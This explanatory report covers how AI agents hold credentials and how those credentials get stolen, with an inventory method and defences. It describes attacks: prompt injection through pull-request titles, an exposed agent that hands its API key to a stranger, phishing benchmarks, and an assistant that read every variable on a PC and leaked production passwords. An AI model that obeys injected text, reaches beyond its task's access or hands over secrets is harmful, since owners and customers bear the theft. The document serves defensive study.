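# Credential theft and key management for autonomous AI agents

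## Keys, tokens and verifiable credentials: how an agent proves who it is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that reads a file or sends a request to a website. Many of those actions happen on services run by someone else. These services admit only callers that present a credential, which is any data the service accepts as proof of identity or permission. A password is a familiar example, but agents mostly use API keys, access tokens, private keys and signed statements. Credential theft means taking credentials without any right to them, and key management means creating, storing, delivering, limiting, replacing and cancelling them.

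The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the agent runtime, starts the model, runs the tools it picks and makes the network connections. When an agent "logs in", the runtime usually attaches the credential to the request.

Few organizations give an agent its own identity. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 21.9% do, 45.6% run their agents on shared API keys, and the rest let agents use credentials that belong to people. If six agents share a key, a service cannot use it to identify which of them made a call, and the owner cannot revoke the key for one agent without cutting off all six.

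In this example, a company uses a release agent to publish its software. When a developer asks for a new version, the agent reads the code repository, builds a package and uploads it to a public package registry, from which customers install it. The agent's runtime holds five items for this job: a non-expiring API key for the language model, a one-hour access token and a 30-day refresh token for the repository, and a 90-day verifiable credential and its private key for publishing.

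### API keys and access tokens

The first call goes to the language model, which an outside provider runs. The runtime sends the developer's request with the API key, a long random string that the provider issued to the company. The provider's server looks up the string, finds the account it belongs to and processes the request if the account is in good standing. The server doesn't check who sent the string, so anyone who has it can use it from any machine until the company cancels it.

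The company controls access to the repository with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. A separate authorization server obtains the person's consent and issues an access token, a string that represents a limited permission. The limits include the token's scope, which is the set of actions and resources it permits. The release agent's token permits only reading one repository.

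The agent reaches that repository through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP connection can involve a user, a host program and several clients, as Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out, and the trust between them may cross the boundaries of organizations. The protocol's current rules on access, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), prescribe roughly this sequence:

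1. The client, the part of the runtime that handles MCP, requests a file without a token. The server refuses with the status code 401 and returns the address of a document that names its authorization server, usually along with the scope that the request needs.
2. The client opens a browser window. The developer signs in at the authorization server and approves the request, and the browser carries a short code back to the client.
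3. The client trades this code for an access token. It names the MCP server for which it wants the token, and it adds a secret that it generated before opening the browser, so that someone who intercepts the code alone cannot use it.
4. The client repeats its request with the token in a header line, and sends the token again with every later request.

The MCP server then checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and that its scope covers the request. It returns another 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and a 403 if the token is valid but its scope is too narrow. Checking which server the token was issued for guards against token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one server and presents it to another that wrongly accepts it (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*).

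One hour is a common lifetime for an access token; the sample response that Jones and Hardt print has the same value, 3,600 seconds. When the hour is over, the client sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, with no developer at the browser. Someone who has copied the refresh token can do this too, for up to 30 days. (Some clients have a secret of their own, which they must present along with the refresh token. The thief then needs that as well.)

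All of this applies only to MCP over HTTP, where authorization is optional. A server that runs on the agent's machine and exchanges text directly with the agent should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings the operating system passes to a process when it starts.

The API key and both of the repository tokens work for anyone who holds them. In OAuth, an access token of this kind is called a bearer token, and the term fits the other two as well. The owner's only protection is to keep the string secret, both in storage and on the way to the service. Jones and Hardt require an encrypted connection and advise against putting a token in a web address, because servers tend to log the addresses they receive.

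### Key pairs and key-bound tokens

A key pair consists of a private key, which the holder keeps secret and never has to send to anyone, and a public key, which the holder can share freely. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature over some data. Anyone with the public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the data since.

To check a caller's identity, a service sends a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. The caller signs the nonce together with the name of the service and returns the signature. An eavesdropper who records the exchange gains little, because the next exchange will use a different nonce and other services will reject a signature that names this one.

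A key-bound token combines this test with an access token. The token contains or points to a public key, and the service accepts the token only with a fresh signature from the matching private key. Suppose a careless log entry exposes the release agent's repository token. If it is a bearer token, the form the MCP rules prescribe, anyone who reads the log can download the code for the rest of the hour. If it is key-bound, they cannot use it without the private key.

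That advantage depends on where the private key is stored. If a runtime keeps the token and the key in the same folder, anyone who copies the folder gets both. This is the reason to store keys in hardware that signs without releasing them.

### Verifiable credentials and decentralized identifiers

Publishing raises a different problem because the registry has never dealt with the release agent and has no account for it. The registry needs evidence that the company allows this agent to publish this package. A registry could issue API keys, but the one in this example accepts verifiable credentials.

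*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes a verifiable credential as a set of claims with a cryptographic proof of who made them. An issuer makes and signs the claims, a holder keeps the credential, and a verifier checks it without having to ask the issuer about each use. Here the issuer is the company, the holder is the release agent and the verifier is the registry. The standard came out of work on driving licences and diplomas, but Sporny and colleagues urge implementers to expect AI systems among the legitimate holders.

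The publishing call could use the format that Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define. In that format the issuer can place the holder's public key inside the signed statement, and the call runs as follows:

1. The registry sends a nonce.
2. The runtime returns the credential with a second signature, which it makes with the agent's private key. This signature covers a hash of the credential (a short fingerprint that changes if the credential does), the nonce and the name of the registry.
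3. The registry checks the company's signature on the credential with the company's public key.
4. It takes the agent's public key out of the credential and checks the second signature with it, along with the nonce and its own name.
5. It checks that the 90 days have not run out, that the company has not revoked the credential, and that the claims cover the package in question.

The company's signature protects the public key inside the credential, so a thief cannot replace that key with their own. The format also lets a holder withhold some claims from a verifier, which may be useful to an agent that shows one credential to several services.

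None of the five steps proves that the claims are true. Sporny and colleagues state that verification establishes who made a statement and that it is current, and that the verifier must decide by its own rules whether to rely on it. The registry still needs a way to confirm that this company owns the package name. If it doesn't check this, any company can issue its own agent a valid permission to overwrite someone else's software.

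Step 3 also assumes that the registry has the company's public key. The registry can get it through a decentralized identifier (DID), a text string that leads to a document containing public keys. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), a W3C candidate standard, gives the example did:example:123456789abcdefghi. The middle part names a method, a set of rules for finding and changing the document, and the last part picks out one identifier within that method. A program called a resolver follows the rules and returns the document. Whoever controls the DID can add a new key to the document without having to change the identifier or the credentials that mention it, but a thief who gains control of the DID can also add a key.

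Whether agents need DIDs is debatable. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that centrally issued identifiers suit agents badly, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that do not trust each other and have no common registrar. That describes an open market of trading bots well, but it fits a company's internal agents much less well, because the company is their registrar. The release agent falls between these cases, since one company runs it but it has to prove its identity to an outside registry. It could do that with either a DID or a public key that the company has already registered by hand.

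### What a thief gains from a copy

The holder's signature in step 2 is optional. Fett and colleagues let the issuer decide whether to include the holder's key and the verifier decide, by policy, whether to require the signature. The W3C model does not by itself prevent replay, the reuse of an intercepted credential. It also allows bearer credentials, which omit the subject's identifier and work like a concert ticket; Sporny and colleagues associate them with low-risk uses. Key-bound tokens always require proof of the holder's key, while API keys and OAuth bearer tokens never do. A verifiable credential requires it only if the issuer has bound the credential to a key and the verifier enforces the binding.

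For the release agent, the outcome of a theft depends on what the thief copied and on how the registry checks.

| What the thief copies | Registry demands the holder's signature | Registry checks only the company's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable credential alone | Can read the claims but cannot publish | Can publish until the credential expires or the company revokes it |
| Private key alone | Can sign as the agent but has no credential to present | Has no credential to present |
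| Both | Can publish until expiry or revocation | Can publish until expiry or revocation |

A few lines of code at the registry account for the difference in the top row. *Binding*, a developer guide for the European digital identity wallet, therefore tells verifiers to check the holder's signature against the bound public key. It treats this check as proof that the issuer gave the credential to the presenter.

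The middle row looks safer than it is. A verifiable credential is hard to keep secret because the holder sends a copy to every verifier, and any of those copies may end up in a log or a backup. A thief who already has the private key needs only one copy to impersonate the agent. The key alone may also be enough at a service that identifies the agent only by its signature, or at an issuer that will send a new credential to anyone who signs with the right key.

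A thief who has both the agent's private key and its credential can do anything at the registry that the agent can, from any machine, and the registry cannot cryptographically tell the two apart. The credential's claims still limit the thief. A credential for one package cannot be used to publish another, because changing the claims would invalidate the company's signature, and signing new claims would require stealing the company's own signing key as well.

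### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

Long before AI agents existed, companies automated their software releases with scripts that held much the same secrets. Three properties of agents make these secrets harder to protect.

Strangers can steer an agent through the text it reads. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that programmers largely fix the steps of ordinary software in advance, whereas an agent can choose its next step based on the task and what it has just read. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Kim and colleagues call the injection direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input, and indirect when the text is in a web page or document that the agent retrieves. For example, a stranger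 might file a bug report in the company's repository that mentions in passing that every release must include a certain extra file. If the model treats this as an instruction, the runtime will sign and upload the package with the file in it, and all five of the registry's steps will succeed because the credential and signature are genuine. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

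An agent also starts other processes. To build a package, the release agent runs commands that may download and execute code from dozens of outside projects. By default, a new process generally inherits its parent's environment, including any credentials there, and can often read the same files. Some agents start other agents and pass on part of their own authority. Otsuka and colleagues say each handover should narrow the permissions, but they find no deployed standard that lets a service verify a chain of several handovers.

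Finally, an agent acts fast, without a person checking each step. The developer in the example approved access once, in a browser, and may not look again while the agent makes several hundred calls. Some of those calls are hard to undo. If the agent publishes a package, a customer's computer can install it within minutes, and withdrawing the package from the registry does not remove it from that computer.

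An ordinary script usually starts with all the credentials it will ever have, but an agent may obtain new credentials or permissions after it has started work, which is called runtime acquisition. MCP has a procedure for this called step-up authorization. Suppose the release agent needs write access to mark the released version in the repository, but its token permits only reading. The server returns a 403 and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers both that scope and those it requested before. According to Model Context Protocol, a client that acts for a user should attempt this or handle the refusal in another suitable way, while a client that acts on its own behalf may attempt it or give up. The authorization server decides whether to grant the wider token and whether a person has to approve it first.

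## Listing an agent's credentials and where they are stored

The first task in securing an agent is to list every credential it can use. The list needs one row per credential, with seven fields:

- the issuer, meaning the person or system that created the credential and can cancel it
- the scope
- the lifetime
- every storage place, including backups
- the people and programs that can read it there
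- whether a reader can copy it and use it elsewhere
- the further credentials that it can obtain

The list should name each credential without including the secret itself, because a file with all the secrets would be the most valuable one on the network for an attacker to steal.

An attacker who can read a password, bearer token or key file can copy it, but they can't copy a private key stored inside a security chip. They can use that key only while they have access to the machine.

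The last field takes the most work, because the answer is usually in another system. A token that permits only reading one repository looks harmless, but if a developer once saved a database password there, anyone with the token can read the password. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, says in its yearly report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), that 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of the public ones.

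### The release agent's credentials

The company in the running example now moves its release agent to a build server, where no developer is there to sign in through a browser. The company replaces the repository's access and refresh tokens with a single code-host token. It also switches to a registry that issues its own publishing tokens, so the agent no longer needs a verifiable credential. A gateway that accepts requests only from the build server adds the language model's API key to each request, so the runtime no longer holds the key.

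The agent also gets a workload key, a private key it uses to prove to the company's other systems that it is the release agent. It starts every job with these three credentials. It can use the workload key to log in to a secrets manager, a service that stores or creates secrets and issues them to authenticated programs according to a policy. The agent can get three more credentials there, including a cloud deployment role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time.

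| Credential | Issuer | Scope | Lifetime | Storage place and readers | Copyable | Can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload key | Company | Log in to the secrets manager as the release agent | No expiry | File on the build server; every program under the agent's account | Yes | Database password, deployment role, chat token |
| Code-host token | Code host | Read and write one repository | 90 days | Environment variable; the runtime and the programs it starts | Yes | None |
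| Registry publishing token | Package registry | Publish one package | 90 days | Configuration file; every program under the agent's account | Yes | None |
| Database password | Company | Read and change the release database | No expiry | Secrets manager; the runtime, once it has fetched the password | Yes | None |
| Cloud deployment role | Cloud provider | Install software on the company's servers; read one signing key | One hour per session | Temporary credentials in memory; the runtime | Yes, for the hour | Token-signing key |
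| Chat token | Chat service | Post in one channel | No expiry | Secrets manager; the runtime, once it has fetched the token | Yes | None |
| Token-signing key | Company | Sign access tokens for 20 internal services | No expiry | Cloud key store; any holder of the deployment role | Yes | Tokens for 20 internal services |

The code-host token has "None" in its last column only because the company has searched the repository and its history and found no secrets.

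The token-signing key in the bottom row is the most dangerous credential. The company's login service uses it to sign access tokens, and 20 internal services accept any token whose signature checks out against the matching public key, so whoever has the signing key can make a valid token for any of them. Looking at the build server alone would not reveal this. The company has to look up the workload key's permissions in the secrets manager, then the deployment role's permissions at the cloud provider, and continue until it finds no new credentials. A thief can follow the same path from one credential to the next.

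### Credentials borrowed from a person

The release agent has its own account, but a coding agent on a laptop usually runs as the person who started it and can open every file and reach every server that person can (Heaton, 2026, *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*). *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what such an agent typically inherits: an SSH key for logging in to remote machines, a GitHub access token, a cloud login, and a publishing token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

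An agent often uses a person's credentials without anyone having decided to lend them. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop, at a company that buys login software from HYPR. The agent needed details of the company's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The engineer had already signed in to AWS through its command-line program, so the agent used that login.

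An inventory of only the credentials issued to this agent would have missed the most important one. A better method is to open a terminal under the agent's account and see which logins work there. For example, the AWS command-line tool can print the account and role it is currently using. Each login found this way belongs in the inventory, along with the name of the person who lent it.

A credential borrowed from a person is worse than the agent's own in nearly every respect. It lets the agent do whatever the person may do, which is generally far more than the task requires. It also has the drawbacks of a shared API key, because services cannot tell the agent's actions from the person's, as Ganesan points out, and the company cannot cancel the credential without locking the person out.

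### Why every program the agent starts can read its files

Operating systems usually decide whether a program may open a file by comparing the file's permissions with the user account the program runs under, regardless of which program it is. Any program it starts normally runs under the same account.

Suppose only the release agent's account has permission to read the workload key's file on the build server. The agent runs a build command, which starts an installer, which runs a script from an outside project that the package depends on. All of these run under the agent's account, so the script can read the key. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because the system decrypts the file for any program with permission to open it.

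The script can find the tokens without searching because coding assistants tend to save them as plain text in the same folder on every machine. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI coding assistants are leaking credentials across predictable file paths* warns that any program running as the same user can read them there. Malware steals tokens this way. The company could prevent this by running builds under a second account that has no access to the key, or in an isolated environment (a container) that doesn't include the key file.

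### Source code

Source code is an especially bad place to store a credential. Everyone who can read the repository can read the credential, every developer's machine gets a copy, and git keeps it in the repository's history even after someone deletes the line.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. Its scanner recognizes particular services' keys by their known formats and uses machine learning to find passwords and other secrets without a fixed format. Keys with known formats made up 55.4% of the total. Another model filters out strings that only resemble secrets, but GitGuardian did not confirm that all of the secrets it counted worked.

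GitGuardian found 34% more secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025 than in 2024, the largest yearly rise it has recorded. Most of this rise probably reflects GitHub's growth. Public commits rose by 42.7% in the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to 1,275,105, much faster than the number of commits.

Over the whole year, commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This gap does not clearly show that coding agents make the problem worse. Claude Code's rate peaked in August and had fallen to the human level by December. For much of the year, its commits also contained about twice as many lines as human ones, which could explain much of the gap.

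### Configuration files

Moving a credential out of the code and into a configuration file helps only if the file stays out of the repository. MCP clients read a file that lists the servers to connect to, with settings for each. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when it tested them. The real number of working secrets is probably higher, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many types. According to the web edition of GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), the most common types of working secrets were Google API keys (19.2%) and PostgreSQL connection strings (14%), which can include the database password.

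Many of these users were following instructions. GitGuardian found that setup guides for popular MCP servers tell people to paste an API key, or a database address containing a user name and password, into the configuration file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) adds that MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but many of the services behind the servers do not, so the server has to hold a long-term key for them.

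*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) estimates how many MCP servers use static credentials, which are API keys or personal access tokens that stay valid for a long time. Skverer's team at Astrix, a security company, collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each README, the page that explains how to install and use a project. By their count, 88% of servers need credentials, 53% use static ones and 8.5% use OAuth.

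These percentages are rough estimates. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the results presumably cover about 3,600 servers. Skverer also suspects that the model was often wrong about whether a server needs credentials. The 88% includes the 26.4% of servers whose credential type the model could not identify, and without them it falls to about 62%. The preference for static keys is better supported, since about 86% of the servers whose credential type was identified used static credentials. However, a README shows only what the developer recommends, and the sample leaned towards popular projects.

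Some agents write secrets into configuration files themselves. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands, and if the user tells it not to ask again, it may save the approved command word for word in a settings file, including any password in the command. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro, a software security company, found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub. Of these, 1,122 held at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. Apiiro counted a value if it matched a known key format or was a password or token next to a public server's address, and if an AI reviewer agreed that it was a secret. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, though one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

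To help keep the file private, Claude Code adds it to the list of files that git ignores on the user's own computer. This has no effect on other computers, or on a file that is already in the repository.

The same file can also end up inside a published package, which matters more for the release agent. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 46,500 npm packages by the security firm Lakera. The scan found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. If the release agent packages its whole working folder, it will send its registry token to every customer. The company should specify which files go into the package and have a program check the finished package before the upload.

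Credentials may also be stored in instruction files, which are notes, usually in plain language, on how an agent should work on a project. Radware's *The New .env* reports that in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through such a file, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a search of the README and setup guide would have missed it.

### Environment variables and logs

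An environment variable is a safer place for a credential than a file in the repository. The variable disappears when the program ends, and nobody can commit it by accident, although its value often comes from a file called .env, which people do commit. Every program the runtime starts also inherits the variable by default, which makes it less safe.

In June 2026, the security team Wiz Research disclosed a flaw in Amazon Q, a coding assistant. According to GitGuardian, the assistant's code editor extension started any MCP server named in a project's configuration file without asking the developer, and the server inherited the developer's AWS credentials. Wiz's test server used them to look up the account and role, then sent the result to an outside machine. Amazon fixed the missing consent step, but an approved server can still inherit whatever is in the environment. The remedy is for the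 runtime to start each program with only the environment variables it needs.

Skverer found that 79% of the servers that use API keys take them from environment variables. Astrix offers a tool that fetches the key from a secrets manager and places it in the server's environment at startup, which removes the copy on disk. The server and any program it starts can still read the variable, so Skverer overstates the protection in saying that no exposed secrets then remain on the machine.

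Credentials end up in logs by accident. A program that crashes may print its whole environment, and a terminal's command history includes any passwords typed in the commands. Many agent runtimes also record each tool call with its result, so if the release agent displays its configuration file once to check a setting, the registry token goes into the log. Companies often copy logs to a central server and keep them for months, so more people may be able to read the token there than on the build server.

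### The model's context and saved memory

The context is the text the model receives with each request: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. When the agent opens a file containing a password, the password becomes part of the context. The runtime typically sends it to the model's provider again with each later request in the session, and the model may repeat it in a commit message or a chat post. An attacker could also ask the model for it by putting the request in a bug report.

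An AI agent can leak credentials without any attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by the news site TechRadar on 22 November, describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the PC instead and leaked live passwords for production systems and tokens for human resources systems. The assistant later admitted the leak. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

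Udinmwen also notes that agents ignore past warnings because they have no institutional memory. Correcting the assistant in one session may therefore have no effect on the next, and removing the production passwords from its environment would have been more reliable. Some agents do save notes between sessions, but this memory is another place where credentials can be stored, and Kim and colleagues list leaks of private data among its risks. If an agent writes a password into its notes, the password can re-enter its context days later during an unrelated task.

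Runtimes may also save whole conversations. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in places including old versions of files, shared team settings files, and chat transcripts that developers had stored in their repositories. It is safest to treat any secret that has entered the context as exposed and replace it.

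### Wallet files

A wallet file holds private keys, and sometimes verifiable credentials, in encrypted form, and a program needs a passphrase to open it. A person can type the passphrase in, but an agent that runs unattended needs it stored where it can read it, so the company puts it in an environment variable or a configuration file on the same machine. Any program that can read both the wallet file and the stored passphrase can then open the wallet.

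The encryption still protects a copy of the file that leaves the machine without the passphrase, such as one in a backup. Anyone who obtains that copy can try passphrases as fast as their hardware allows. A long random passphrase will withstand this, unlike a memorable word.

### Searching for copies

The same credential is often stored in several of these places at once. The best evidence comes from a 2025 attack in which malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from the machines of people who installed infected npm packages. GitGuardian analysed the secrets taken from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different ones, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Automated build servers, like the one that runs the release agent, made up 59% of the machines. The malware did not reach the folders where agents keep their memory,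 so GitGuardian considers its figures conservative.

The company should therefore search for each credential by its value. A scanner can store a fingerprint of the secret and compare it with everything on the build server, in the logs, in saved transcripts and in the repository's history. The search also has to include chat and ticket systems. In GitGuardian's data on leaks inside companies, 28% of incidents involved secrets that were only in tools such as Slack and Jira, and 4% involved secrets in both those tools and code.

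The inventory lists each copy of a credential as another place where that credential is stored. Deleting a copy is not enough, because someone may already have read it and other copies may survive. Apiiro found 734 secrets in old versions of Claude Code's settings file that no longer appeared in any current version, usually because someone had deleted the file. According to The Hacker News, Apiiro advises replacing every secret the file has ever held before cleaning up.

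## How credentials are stolen from agents

An attacker who wants the credentials in such an inventory can deceive the agent or run malicious software on its machine. To deceive the agent, the attacker only has to get the model to read some text, but the model may refuse to hand anything over. Malicious software reads the credentials straight from a file or an environment variable, so the model has no chance to refuse, but getting that software onto the machine is hard.

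### Asking an exposed agent for its key

The simplest deception is to ask the agent for a credential. This can work if strangers can reach the agent and the agent can read the credential. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, lost an API key this way in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web application that was accessible from the internet. The application was supposed to admit only people who signed in with Google. It was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model had written it from plain-language requests. A flaw made authentication fail open, so when the login check stopped working, the application admitted everyone. It gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the public for several days.

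METR suspects that the attacker found the server in certificate transparency lists, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. An attacker can search these lists for new sites whose names suggest AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent on the server for its model provider's API key, and the agent revealed it.

The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to keep access to it. In this report, copy theft means taking a copy of a credential and leaving, and a resident attacker is one who stays inside the runtime or keeps steering the agent. This attacker copied the API key and prepared to stay. Fixing the Google login would not have been enough, because a copied API key works from any machine and an SSH login does not pass through the web application.

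Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff run large evaluations, so they were used to heavy usage and to rate-limit errors, which a provider returns when an account sends too many requests, though many of these errors were spurious. Not all users of METR's internal dashboard could see data on rate-limited requests. METR also received no bill, because the model's developer had granted the credits for free. It had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

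When the staff realized that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They stopped the server, revoked all of the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the machine. METR and an outside security firm found no compromise beyond the one API key. The damage stayed small because the key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to METR's keys for unreleased ones. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, and now reviews applications before researchers put them on the internet.

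The clearest sign of the theft was the rise in usage. Requests made with a stolen key carry valid credentials, so a provider can suspect misuse only from their volume, timing or source address. A company whose agents normally make a steady number of calls could have noticed the change sooner than METR did.

Criminals also buy stolen model keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. The tool's buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the attack.

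An attacker who can reach the agent through another channel does not need an open web application. *Phishing the agent*, by Okta, a company that sells login software, describes a test in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an IT helpdesk administrator. The user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some items in the Mac's built-in password store. The agent retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the store and sent it to an attacker through a Telegram bot. In another Okta test, the instructions told the agent that it had a credential management tool but did not tell it to reveal anything, and it still disclosed passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens. These individual demonstrations do not show how often agents disclose credentials.

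### Prompt injection

An attacker who cannot prompt an agent directly may still be able to write text that the agent will read. The best-documented theft by this method is Comment and Control, a 2026 demonstration that security engineer Aonan Guan developed with Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong.

The targets were agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated jobs for a code repository. One common job is to have an agent review each pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The job needs an API key for the model and usually a token for the repository. The attack has three stages:

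1. The attacker opens a pull request and puts an instruction to the agent in its title.
2. The job starts and passes the title to the model along with the rest of the pull request.
3. The model follows the instruction, and the agent posts a credential from its own environment as a comment, where the attacker can read it.

According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review posted its own API key through a prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan confirmed the attack also worked against Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

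The attacker needs only a GitHub account and a repository where an outsider's pull request starts an agent that holds secrets. Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository. OODA Loop notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs for pull requests from forks, but this depends on how the owner has set up the job.

GitHub carries both the instruction and the stolen key, so the attacker does not need a server. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar addresses would not have helped, because the agent needs access to GitHub to do its job. Ganesan attributes the leak to the secrets being in the agent's environment and the agent treating untrusted text as instructions. Removing either weakness would have prevented the leak, but the first is much easier to remove with ordinary software.

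This attack leaves a visible trace, with the instruction in the title and the key in a comment on the same page.

Ganesan describes related attacks on coding agents in 2025 and 2026. In some, crafted branch names caused agents to send out tokens. In others, a settings file in the repository bypassed the prompt asking users whether to trust a project. According to Ganesan, these attacks worked because the safeguards ran inside the agent, where the content they were supposed to guard against could switch them off.

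The release agent has both weaknesses behind Comment and Control. Its code-host token is in an environment variable, and it reads bug reports from strangers. It can also write to the repository, so it could publish the token there.

### False login pages and false tools

In phishing, the attacker imitates a service that the victim trusts and waits for the victim to sign in. Phishing an agent requires a convincing page, a way to lead the agent there (such as an email), and an agent that has passwords or can fetch them. The attacker doesn't need to give the agent hidden instructions, because signing in is a normal part of many tasks and the agent can hand over a password while doing what the user asked.

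Even an agent with no passwords can help an attacker steal them from its user. *Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes a test of Comet, an AI browser that can handle its user's email. Guardio sent an email, supposedly from an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo, with a link to a real phishing page. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it and prompted the user to enter their credentials. A person who would have been suspicious of the email might well trust a request from their own browser.

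In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents give credentials away. They built 15 fictional services and gave seven models made-up account details. Each phishing case was paired with a legitimate login and differed from it in one of eight ways, such as a misspelled domain, a numerical address or a certificate warning. The test counted what the agent submitted, regardless of what it said afterwards.

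When the user supplied an address and asked the agent to sign in, the leak rate ranged from 19.9% of phishing runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. All seven models leaked less often when the user only asked them to sort an inbox, with rates of 1.8% for both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 40.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this improvement came from the agents doing less work, as Opus 4.8 also failed to submit any form in 88.3% of the legitimate inbox cases.

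In one-eighth of the phishing cases behind these rates, the agent was at the correct domain but on an unencrypted connection, which many people would not call phishing. An attacker able to intercept the network traffic could still read the password. When told to sign in, Opus 4.8 leaked the password in 90.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% of the cases with a misspelled domain. Without the unencrypted cases, its overall leak rate when told to sign in would fall from 31.2% to about 23%.

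In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much more reassuring results. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents based on six models ordinary tasks to carry out on them. The sites deceived the agents in 11% to 35% of episodes, depending on the model, but most of the harm came from payments. The agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that involved a payment and in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In a separate breakdown by fraud technique, the rate for credential phishing was 7%.

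The choice of models cannot fully explain the gap, because both groups tested GPT-5.6 Luna. It fell for 6% of the credential-phishing sites in ScamWorld, but in CredLeakBench it leaked credentials in 49.9% of phishing runs when told to sign in and in 20.3% when sorting an inbox. The gap more likely comes from where the warning signs were. Wu and colleagues made sure each website showed a sign of fraud before the agent could complete the harmful step, whereas in most CredLeakBench cases only the address or the connection was wrong.

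Agents seem to judge a page mostly by what it displays, and a careful attacker can copy a real login page exactly. Ahmed and colleagues found that agents rarely check where they are sending a password unless someone prompts them to. In ScamWorld, hiding the web address from three of the models changed the deception rate by only two percentage points.

Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, gives an example of an agent that did check the address, but too late. Asked to open a shared document, Claude Opus 4.6 followed a link to an imitation of the company's file-sharing site, took the user's real password from the vault and submitted it. Only then did it warn the user that the domain was a fake. This was the best of the eight models tested, with a safety score of 92.4%. The worst scored 34.9%. (The score gives partial credit for behavior such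 as warning the user, so it is not a leak rate.)

In one of Meller's 30 scenarios, which used no fake site, a user asked the agent to forward a colleague's meeting notes to a coworker. The notes contained database passwords and access keys. Every model forwarded the notes on every run without mentioning the credentials.

Written guidance reduces these failures substantially. All eight of Meller's models scored above 94% when given about 1,200 words of security advice, including a rule to examine a domain before opening it. The company behind the test, 1Password, sells password managers and has an interest in the subject, but academic tests also found that guidance helps. Wu and colleagues cut the deception rate of three models by 24 percentage points with a one-sentence warning, though task completion on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official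 domains and told it to compare them with the address. This lowered its leak rate on phishing attempts from 71.9% to 22.4%, which is still far too high for an agent that holds a production password.

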